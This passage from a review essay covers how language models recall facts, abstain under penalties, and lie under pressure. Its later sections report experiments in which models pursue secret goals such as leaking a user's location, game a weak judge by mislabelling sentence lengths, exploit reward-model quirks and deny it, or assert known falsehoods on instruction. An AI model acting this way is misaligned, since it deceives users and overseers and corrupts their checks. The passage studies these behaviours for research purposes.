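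The model also recalls the citation, so when it reconstructs a false fact, it may reconstruct a source to match, as LLaMA-2 did when it summarised a nonexistent paper on detritivores. And when thousands of pages contain the same fact, a correct citation shows only that a document supports the answer, not that the model learned it there. A separate search can find a supporting document without any labels in the weights. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a system to rank training documents by how well they support an answer. On deliberately disguised questions, its top ten results included the right document 13.2 percentage points more often than those of the best ordinary search.

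A judge trained on a model's internal features, as in the human theory, needs examples of answers whose source is known, like those in AttriWiki. It cannot invent citations because it produces none, but it can pick a source that was available to the model but not used, and each new model needs its own judge. Telling training documents apart would require examples of which document produced which answer, which nobody has for ordinary training. As with judging authorship, identifying whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights does not show whether the recall is true.

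Gershman proposed in 2019 that the brain has a discriminator that learns to tell real material from a generator's imitations. Training a model this way would need the least preparation, because the examples could be sentences from documents and sentences the model wrote, and nobody would have to mark which were true. Suppose that the sentence about Obama's birthplace ends with "Honolulu" 95% of the time in documents and 70% of the time when the model writes it, and with "Chicago" 1% and 20% of the time. By Gershman's formula, the best possible discriminator would give "Chicago" a 5% chance of being real (0.01/(0.01 + 0.20)) and "Honolulu" a 58% chance (0.95/(0.95 + 0.70)). It could therefore reject wrong answers that are associated with the subject, which probes mostly miss.

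But the discriminator could do so only if it had learned the facts better than the generator, which would make it a second memory. If neither has seen a person's birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365 in both the documents and the model's output, so the discriminator can only give a 50% chance that a date came from a document. It would also accept a myth that documents often repeat, and might reject true sentences because they resemble the model's output. Training the two against each other might lower the generator's probability of "Chicago" from 20% towards 1%, but for the unknown birthdays it could only make the invented answers more convincing.

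### Keeping the facts outside the model

A rival answer is to keep facts out of the weights, so that the model has to fetch them from somewhere with a record of their source. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moved simple facts about named people and things into a database during training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended the idea to facts in any wording. Small models first mark the facts in the training text, and the penalty then skips the marked words:

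$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here *M* is the set of positions inside marked facts, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token. Training doesn't reward the model for memorising "Honolulu", but the model learns to recognise that a fact belongs at that point. There, it uses its activations as a search query and copies the closest database entry into its text. Each entry links to the document it came from.

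With only 360 million parameters, the model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. That is close to GPT-4o-mini's score and above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3. Switching off the database lowered the model's score to 0.5, so the facts were stored outside the weights.

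The model still made many errors. Outside evidence supported only 33% of the statements in its biographies, up from 12% for the ordinary model. On questions about obscure subjects, most errors came from fetching the wrong entry. Because that entry has a genuine source, the model can state a fact about the wrong person and still have a source for it. The model also failed to search when it should have, and forcing it to search raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Feldman and colleagues add that building the index takes a lot of computing, and that nobody yet knows how to adapt it when later training changes the model.

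Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, suppressed parametric memory more bluntly. They replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", did the same to questions and documents when the model was used, and restored the names in its answers. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version trained on 20 billion tokens, accuracy on one test without documents fell from 33.8% to 3.7%, but accuracy on another test, with a passage to read, rose from 49.8% to 56.7%. In a version with less training and a search tool, the share of unsupported answers on a set of real search queries fell from 21.5% to 13.2%, partly because the model searched more often.

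A model that relies on search has almost no facts to draw on when the search fails. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a model that cited from memory did better than one that relied on search when the search results were poor, and worse when they were good. Combining the two methods generally worked best. The search-based method needed about 130 times as much input text per question as the memory-based one.

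An ordinary model may also ignore the evidence it gets. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the wording mattered as much as the model. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. A model with no facts of its own should follow its evidence more consistently, but it would have no knowledge to contradict a false document.

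## Whether models can learn to withhold doubtful answers

The people who took the guided tour left most of it out of their accounts, and the results did not show how much they had forgotten and how much they remembered but doubted. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) had earlier separated the two in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. They asked people the same questions twice, requiring every answer the first time and allowing blanks the second, and measured how much accuracy people gained by withholding doubtful answers. They paid participants by a rule that Kalai and colleagues have since proposed for scoring language models, and several groups now train models with it.

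### A candidate, an estimate and a criterion

Koriat and Goldsmith describe the decision to report a memory in four steps. One of their questions asked for the first emperor of Rome, and a person might answer it like this:

1. They retrieve the best candidate they can find, "Augustus".
2. They estimate how likely it is to be right, say 70%. Psychologists call this monitoring.
3. They compare the estimate with a criterion, the lowest probability at which they are willing to answer. The criterion depends on what a right answer would gain them and what a mistake would cost.
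4. They report the answer if the estimate reaches the criterion, and otherwise say that they don't know.

In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. Some wrote in their answers and others chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. They won one shekel (roughly 50 US cents) for each right answer. For each wrong answer, about half of them lost one shekel and the others lost ten.

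| | Had to answer | Could skip, small penalty | Could skip, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers: accuracy of those given | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Written answers: share of all questions right | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options: accuracy of answers given | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options: share of all questions right | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

Students who wrote their answers and faced the small penalty gave up about one right answer in five, and their accuracy rose by 30 percentage points. The group facing the large penalty had done better in the first round, which made the larger penalty appear to raise accuracy further without losing more right answers. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

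Only about 1% of answers changed between the two rounds, and as many got worse as got better. The students retrieved the same candidate answers both times, so the gain in accuracy came from choosing which ones to report. This is some of the most direct evidence that people have a check on recall that can work without changing what they recall.

The students relied on their confidence slightly more than its accuracy justified. For written answers, their confidence correlated at 0.87 with being right and at 0.97 with the decision to report, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers assumed a fixed criterion for each student, they reproduced 92% of all decisions.

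The same method also resolved an old disagreement. Eyewitness researchers put more trust in what people volunteer than in their answers to direct questions. Yet in word-list experiments, people get more items right when they choose from options than when they recall freely. In three experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith let people skip items in both kinds of test, and the two groups were then almost equally accurate. Free recall had looked more accurate only because people could leave things out. When a single mistake would cost them all their winnings, a quarter of the participants made no mistakes.

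### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *λ* points. If the candidate has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ* on average. This is more than 0 when *c* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). A tester who wants people to answer only above some confidence *t* can therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*):

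$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(1-t) > (1-c)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > t.$$

The small penalty in Haifa was 1, which makes *t* 0.5. The large one was 10, which makes *t* 10/11, or about 0.91. The students' estimated criteria averaged 0.61 and 0.84. The students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so they were a little too cautious when the penalty was small and too bold when it was large.

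Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to state a confidence threshold in every question. A question might include the instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (Their paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary grading, in which a wrong answer loses no points, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. A model that never states a falsehood would therefore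 score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much as long as the main tests reward guessing. Search does not remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

They want the threshold stated because a model can't adjust its caution to a hidden penalty. The smaller the penalty, the bolder the best-scoring model would be. If the question gives the threshold, a single model can score best at every level by adjusting how cautious it is, as the students partly did.

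To see what a threshold does, suppose a model has candidate answers to 100 questions. Its confidence is 0.9 in 40 of the answers, 0.6 in 30 and 0.2 in the other 30. The model is well calibrated, so 36, 18 and 6 of them are right, respectively.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 20 | −60 |
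| Answer above 0.5 | 54 | 16 | 77% | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| Answer above 0.75 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 36 | 32 | 24 |

Each policy gets the best score under the penalty that matches it. As the threshold rises, withholding loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Withholding the 30 weakest candidates avoids 24 errors and loses 6 right answers, while withholding the next 30 avoids only 12 errors and loses 18. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in their simulations and in the students' results.

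If the model instead assigns 0.6 to every one of the same candidates, it is still perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 are right. But with a threshold of 0.5 it answers everything and is 60% accurate, and with a threshold of 0.75 it answers nothing. Calibration is therefore not enough to make abstaining useful. The estimates also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

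### Sydney, Mozart and other confident mistakes

In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, which many people answer confidently but wrongly. For example, many say that Sydney, rather than Canberra, is the capital of Australia, or that Mozart or Beethoven, rather than Schubert, wrote the "Unfinished Symphony". Students again won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

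On the ordinary questions, accuracy rose from 28% when the students had to answer to 75% when they could skip. On the deceptive questions, it rose from 12% to only 21%, far below the 50% they needed to break even. The students used similar criteria for both kinds of question, and their decisions to answer or skip still followed their confidence closely. But the correlation between their confidence and being right was only 0.26 on the deceptive questions, compared with 0.90 on the ordinary ones.

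The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers put together a set of ordinary but very difficult questions. When students had to answer, they got 11% of these right, about the same as for the deceptive questions. When they could skip questions, 63% of the answers they gave were right. They knew about as little on both sets, but on the ordinary questions they could tell when they didn't know.

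People who name Sydney as Australia's capital make the same kind of error as a model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace. A strong association produces the wrong answer and also makes it feel right. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training could not single out such errors in LLaMA. Raising the confidence threshold for answering does not solve this problem in people or in models. Someone who is 95% sure of Sydney will give that answer under either of the penalties used in the Haifa experiments.

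### Penalising errors in training

Developers can build the same rule into reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give the better ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *λ* for a wrong answer, with *λ* depending on the use. It suggests a *λ* of 1 for homework help, which makes the threshold 0.5, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which makes it 0.99. In similar experiments with several models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining changed the balance between right answers and hallucinations. An influential version, TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses fixed rewards for the three outcomes. According to *TIAR* (2026),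 it reduced hallucination, whereas rewarding only right answers encouraged guessing.

Such training can go wrong because it usually compares each reply with the other replies to the same question. If all eight replies attempt an answer, there is no abstention to reward, however large the penalty for wrong answers. The model can also learn to abstain too often. Suppose six replies to a hard question are wrong and score −1, while two abstain and score 0. The average is −0.75, so both abstentions score above average and become more likely. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions provided most of the signal about abstaining. With fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the model began to abstain far too much early in training and never recovered. Once every reply is "I don't know", all of them score 0 and there is no correct answer to reward. *Abstention as an Action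 Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also deals with this kind of collapse.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study here because it compares training the model itself with training a separate check. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, without letting it reason before answering. They trained only on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and tested on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. They scored a right answer 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − *t*.

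In one approach, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain, trying four recipes with three runs each. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a second copy, the selector, to judge whether a candidate answer to a question was right. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. The researchers then used 500 other questions to convert its scores into calibrated probabilities, and the system gave an answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. As an alternative that took less compute, they calibrated the original model's own judgement of its answers in the same way.

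These are the results per 100 questions, worked out from the reported rates and averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: right | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Untrained model's own judgement, calibrated | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
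| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Every method removed most of the errors but also lost many right answers. On TriviaQA, the selector removed the most errors and lost the fewest right answers. Of its answers, 85.5% were right, compared with 57% of the untrained model's, but it gave 19 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labelled examples to rescale the model's own judgement, it did not improve, so the selector's advantage over the calibrated judgement did not come merely from having more examples. The selector must have learned something new about the questions and answers, perhaps which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Training the three selectors took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours.

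The differences between the reinforcement learning recipes were inconsistent from run to run, and each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might still do better. The reward itself clearly matters. In an earlier phase with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.03 points per TriviaQA question when it was trained with a penalty for errors, compared with −0.13 when it was rewarded only for right answers.

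However, the trained models did not learn to adjust to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered by the model trained with the best recipe fell by only 2 percentage points. The share fell by about as much for a control version trained with a penalty that ignored the stated threshold. The models had become more cautious in general but had not learned the rule that Kalai and colleagues hope for. With the selector, which applies the threshold from outside the model, the share of questions answered fell from about 41% to 21%.

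### New questions and lost answers

This caution carried over poorly to NQ-Open, where every method scored below zero and a system that always said "I don't know" would have done better. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were much too high. At the threshold of 0.85, only 66% of the answers it released were right.

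Ranking therefore transferred better than calibration. Poor calibration is less serious than poor ranking, because a developer with a few hundred marked answers from a new field could recalibrate the selector. Grading errors may also explain part of the calibration failure. The automatic grader accepted only listed answers, and a person who reviewed 150 responses found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open rose to almost exactly zero.

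In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer or abstain, then made it give its best guess whenever it abstained, a step Terven and colleagues did not take. *I-CALM*'s method is much like the one from Haifa, and it shows how many errors the model avoided and how many right answers it withheld. *I-CALM* changed only the prompt and involved no training, so its results show how well existing models can choose whether to answer.

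The questions came from PopQA, a test that covers many obscure facts. When the researchers simply told GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions.

A more detailed prompt asked for a confidence rating, listed principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini then withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if

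$$c - (1-c) > 0.4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > 0.7.$$

But only 64.5% of the answers it chose to give were right. Each should have had at least a 70% chance of being right, so either the model was overconfident or it did not follow the rule. Zong and colleagues got slightly better results for this model when they ignored its decisions about when to answer, ranked its answers by stated confidence, and kept the same number from the top. For the other two models they tested, the longer prompt worked better than this ranking.

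### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that shows how often current models guess. It has 3,000 factual questions on a broad range of topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models may decline to answer. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}.$$

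*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

Astra's rate of 59% covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. A model that knows a great deal can have a high rate and few errors. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 59% would be wrong on 59% of the other 40%, or about 24% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and has a rate of only 40% would be wrong on 32% of all questions. Astra answers more of this test's questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

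The rate mainly reflects how cautious a model is. In the example with 100 candidates, answering everything gives a rate of 100%. A threshold of 0.5 leaves 16 wrong answers among the 46 questions not answered correctly, or 35%, and a threshold of 0.75 gives 6%. The model's knowledge and its ability to judge that knowledge are the same in all three cases. A model that always declined would have a rate of 0%.

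A model with a lower rate may be better at recognising its errors, or it may simply need more confidence before it answers. The rate alone cannot distinguish these, because Artificial Analysis does not ask for a guess after a model declines. The rate can fall without a loss of accuracy, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had done this, reducing the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. The firm revised its questions in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the newer figures. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains of that Google model partly to fewer hallucinations. Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall result on AA-Omniscience when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

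Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score for the test, calculated by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and ignoring refusals. This is equivalent to the small Haifa penalty, with a threshold of 0.5.

The firm's main ranking treats guessing differently. In the version Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If a model got 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, got 750 wrong and declined 750, answering one of the declined questions correctly would add about 0.0017 points to its total out of 100, and answering it wrongly would subtract about 0.0033. Guessing would raise its expected total only if the guess had more than a two-in-three chance of being right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although the models are not told the threshold. But HLE-Diamond,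 another test in the same ranking, counts for 10% and scores only whether the answer is right, so wrong guesses there still carry no penalty.

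## Whether honesty can be trained apart from knowledge

If honesty is separate from knowledge, training should be able to make a model report what it takes to be true more often without changing what it takes to be true. A model should also be able to learn more facts without becoming more or less honest. Penalizing wrong answers can make a model more careful, but that result doesn't show whether the model detects its uncertainty more often or only acts on it more readily.

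To test this, researchers have to compare a model's statement with its belief as well as with the truth. For Obama's birthplace, there are four cases:

| Model's belief | Model's statement | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | Honolulu | Yes | Yes |
| Honolulu | Chicago | No | No |
| Chicago | Chicago | Yes | No |
| Chicago | Honolulu | No | Yes |

Honesty training improves an answer only when the model believes something true but says something false. If a model believed "Chicago" but gave the correct answer, "Honolulu", becoming honest would make it answer incorrectly.

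### Lies under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made this comparison for 30 models, using 1,500 situations that people had written to tempt a model to lie. It works as follows:

1. Each situation concerns a claim whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).
2. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for someone whom the true figure would embarrass.
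3. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the claim neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If all the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
4. Another model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie. Evasive answers, and cases where the model has no consistent belief, do not count as lies.

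Human labels for 150 cases matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time. Among ten well-known models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The researchers then took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time, so in most cases it could still report the belief it had just contradicted.

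Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have true beliefs more often (a correlation of 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60).

The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. Suppose a large model has a consistent belief in 90% of situations and contradicts half of those beliefs. It lies in 45% of situations, so its honesty score is 55%. A small model has a consistent belief in only 50% of situations and contradicts 60% of those beliefs, so it lies in 30% and scores 70%. The small model gets the higher honesty score although it contradicts a larger share of its beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more beliefs to contradict. Some later work therefore uses a normalised score that counts only the cases with an identifiable belief. In this example, the large model would score 50%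 and the small one 40%.

Under the same rules, MASK hardly measures hallucination. A model that invents a different birthday each time has no consistent belief, so no date it gives can be a lie. MASK also counts a model that answers "Chicago" every time as honest, even if that is wrong. In about a quarter of the test's cases, the prompt supplies the facts, so those cases do not involve parametric memory.

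### Newer models

The negative trend has not held for every newer model. Honesty scores on the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, range from 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% with reasoning switched on, while Mistral Medium 3 scores 43%. Reasoning does not reliably raise scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without it and 82% with it, but OpenAI's o3-mini scores 50% at low effort and 47% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

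The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalised scores of around 45% for Code World Model and most of the models it was compared with, against 88% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), another study using the MASK method found very different levels of honesty even among models of similar size and accuracy. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent researcher ran the test on seven newer models. Most fell on or below the old trend line, but two of the most accurate were far more honest than it predicts.

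If models with about the same knowledge can differ this widely in honesty, something other than knowledge must explain the difference. Post-training is the most likely cause, although these comparisons cannot isolate its effect. Ren and colleagues found one clue when they had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes also lied less on MASK.

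Knowledge has also grown without a change in honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a factual test, compared with about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. Its honesty score on MASK was 95.4%, the same as the previous best, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, was among those that had reached it. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room for MASK to show improvement.

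Honesty can also decline in a more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows developers' instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. But it is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has finished a task. So even if honesty is separate from knowledge, it may not be a single trait.

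### Changing one model's honesty

Changing the honesty of a single model provides stronger evidence, because its knowledge can stay nearly constant. The simplest method, instructing the model to be honest and truthful, raised the MASK scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 points. Adjusting their activations towards those produced by an honest prompt raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

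*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did better with Llama 3.3 70B. Three ways of steering its activations towards honesty raised its MASK score from 54% to between 76% and 81%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

The clearest result comes from *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which removed a small set of weights that seemed to matter when a model was ordered to lie. On 100 new questions with three new wordings of the order, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave a plain false answer 68% of the time and a correct one 32%. After the edit, it gave a false answer 8% of the time and a correct one 92%. Nobody had taught the model any facts in between, so the correct answers must already have been stored in it. Its ability to predict ordinary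 text hardly changed.

Two controls make it unlikely that the edit worked just by disrupting the model. Removing random weights of similar size left false answers at 66.5%. On a broader set of tests, a version of the edit based on instructions to paraphrase truthfully barely changed the rate of lying, although it removed 91% of the same weights. Telling the model to be honest was much less effective than the edit and left false answers at 56%.

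The edit did less for some other models, lowering the lying rate of a small Gemma model only from 34% to 30%. The lies were told on command, so the edit may have weakened obedience to one kind of order without creating a wider preference for the truth. But it still meets the requirement that honesty change while knowledge stays fixed.

### Training models to admit mistakes

Prompts and edits act on specific situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether honesty learned in one situation spreads to others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors, then tested whether it would admit to something quite different. The 770 training conversations used 385 school-level questions. In half of the conversations, the model answered correctly and, when asked whether its answer was true, said yes. In the other half, it gave a false answer and, when asked,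 admitted this.

The researchers gave the model a long task with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one test, it had to book flights for conference visitors, but only with American Airlines, even when other flights were much cheaper. In another, it had to organise a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had pursued a hidden goal.

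Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. After training, it almost always admitted the goal, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the conversations with no hidden goal. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the goals after training. Only what it said about them changed, as one would expect if honest reporting is separate from the behaviour being reported.

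A further experiment tested whether the admissions have to match the truth or the model's belief. The researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. In one set of training conversations, the model called its usual wrong answer false and the right answer true. Training on this set mostly eliminated the spread of honesty to hidden goals. In the other set, the model confirmed the wrong answer it believed and rejected the right one. Training on that set restored much of the effect, even though the conversations were full of false statements.

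This result is impressive support for the trait view, because the model learned to report its own belief more often, whether or not the belief was true. But it also means that a developer who corrects a model's sincere errors in such training may teach it something other than honesty, because a model that admits to an error it does not believe it made is misreporting its belief.

Other results show answering and reporting are not fully separate in ordinary training. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give the false answers without the admissions, its accuracy in judging its own answers fell from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Training on the admissions alone, with the false answers supplied as text the model was not trained to produce, led to much weaker honesty about hidden goals. The model apparently had to learn both to make the mistake and to admit it.

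Li and colleagues caution that the order to keep the goal secret may have been a weak incentive. They also note that the training made the model follow developers' instructions less often when these conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%), so the model may have made some confessions because it was disobeying the order of secrecy, though they doubt this is the main cause. Finally, the goals they tested were written in the prompt, and a model that had picked up a goal in training might be unable to put it into words. This last caveat applies even more strongly to facts, because a model can reread its prompt but not its training data.

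### A report with its own reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for everything about a reply, so a model can earn points for appearing correct. OpenAI has tried training models to write a second output, called a confession, and rewarding it only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where callers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and still keep what they gained from the offence.

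The confession lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to score well, even if the judge of confessions can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then gives the better expected score. A denial in the confession might also fool the judge half of the time. But a model that cheated can instead point to the line of code that does it, which the judge can easily check. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half of the time, it scores better than a denial.

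An experiment with word counts tested this. One request was for a letter from a famous chef about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly judged both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model being trained learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. Its poor counting affected the scoring of confessions just as much, yet the confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all the violations. The confession for the chef's letter said that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

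Honesty in the report improved while the main answers became more deceptive, which is strong evidence that training can make the two diverge, even within one set of weights. The result is narrow, however, because a miscounted sentence stays in the text, where the model can reread it.

On other tests, training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the trained model more often named the failure outright in its confession, where previously it had said it was unsure whether the failure had occurred. Results appeared to decline on a test in which models deliberately do badly, though in most of those confessions the model admitted submitting wrong answers and left out only the motive. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may be honest about everything its confession covers and still miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

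### An honest reviewer that can be switched off

Confession training still changes the weights that produce the answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts honesty into a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. It is then switched on with a prompt to review the answer honestly, and the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Users never see the review, and the program removes it before the conversation continues. Since the adapter plays no part in the answers, training it cannot damage the model's knowledge.

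They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a scoring system and to deny doing so. One quirk was that answers scored higher if they mentioned countries' populations. Because the quirks are fictional, someone who sees only the answers cannot know that such details affect the score.

| Reviewer | Tainted answers caught | Clean answers passed |
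|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no knowledge of the quirks, so its 46% is what a reviewer could catch from the text alone. The adapter caught twice as many, and its reviews often named the quirk involved, because it gave access to knowledge already in the model it was added to.

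The separation is less complete than the design suggests. In the most accurate versions, the model reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter on, so the reviewer did not work from the activations that had produced the answer. When the researchers made it use the original activations, overall accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87%. They also trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts.

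The adapter was generally good at detecting kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training, but it was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that other misbehaviour involves knowingly acting against the user, whereas a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. To detect this, the model would have to distinguish what it made up from what it retrieved from training data. The adapter had learned honesty without learning this ability, which psychologists call source monitoring.

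That explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that steering Llama 3.3 70B produced smaller gains on statistics. It is also unclear whether the model, when it does practise on invented statistics, learns to recognise its own inventions or only what an invented statistic usually looks like.

### Traits that change together

Several experiments count against a clean separation. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for directions in the activations of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. For hallucination, they compared activations from answers that invented facts with activations from answers that did not:

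$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{inventing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not inventing}}.$$

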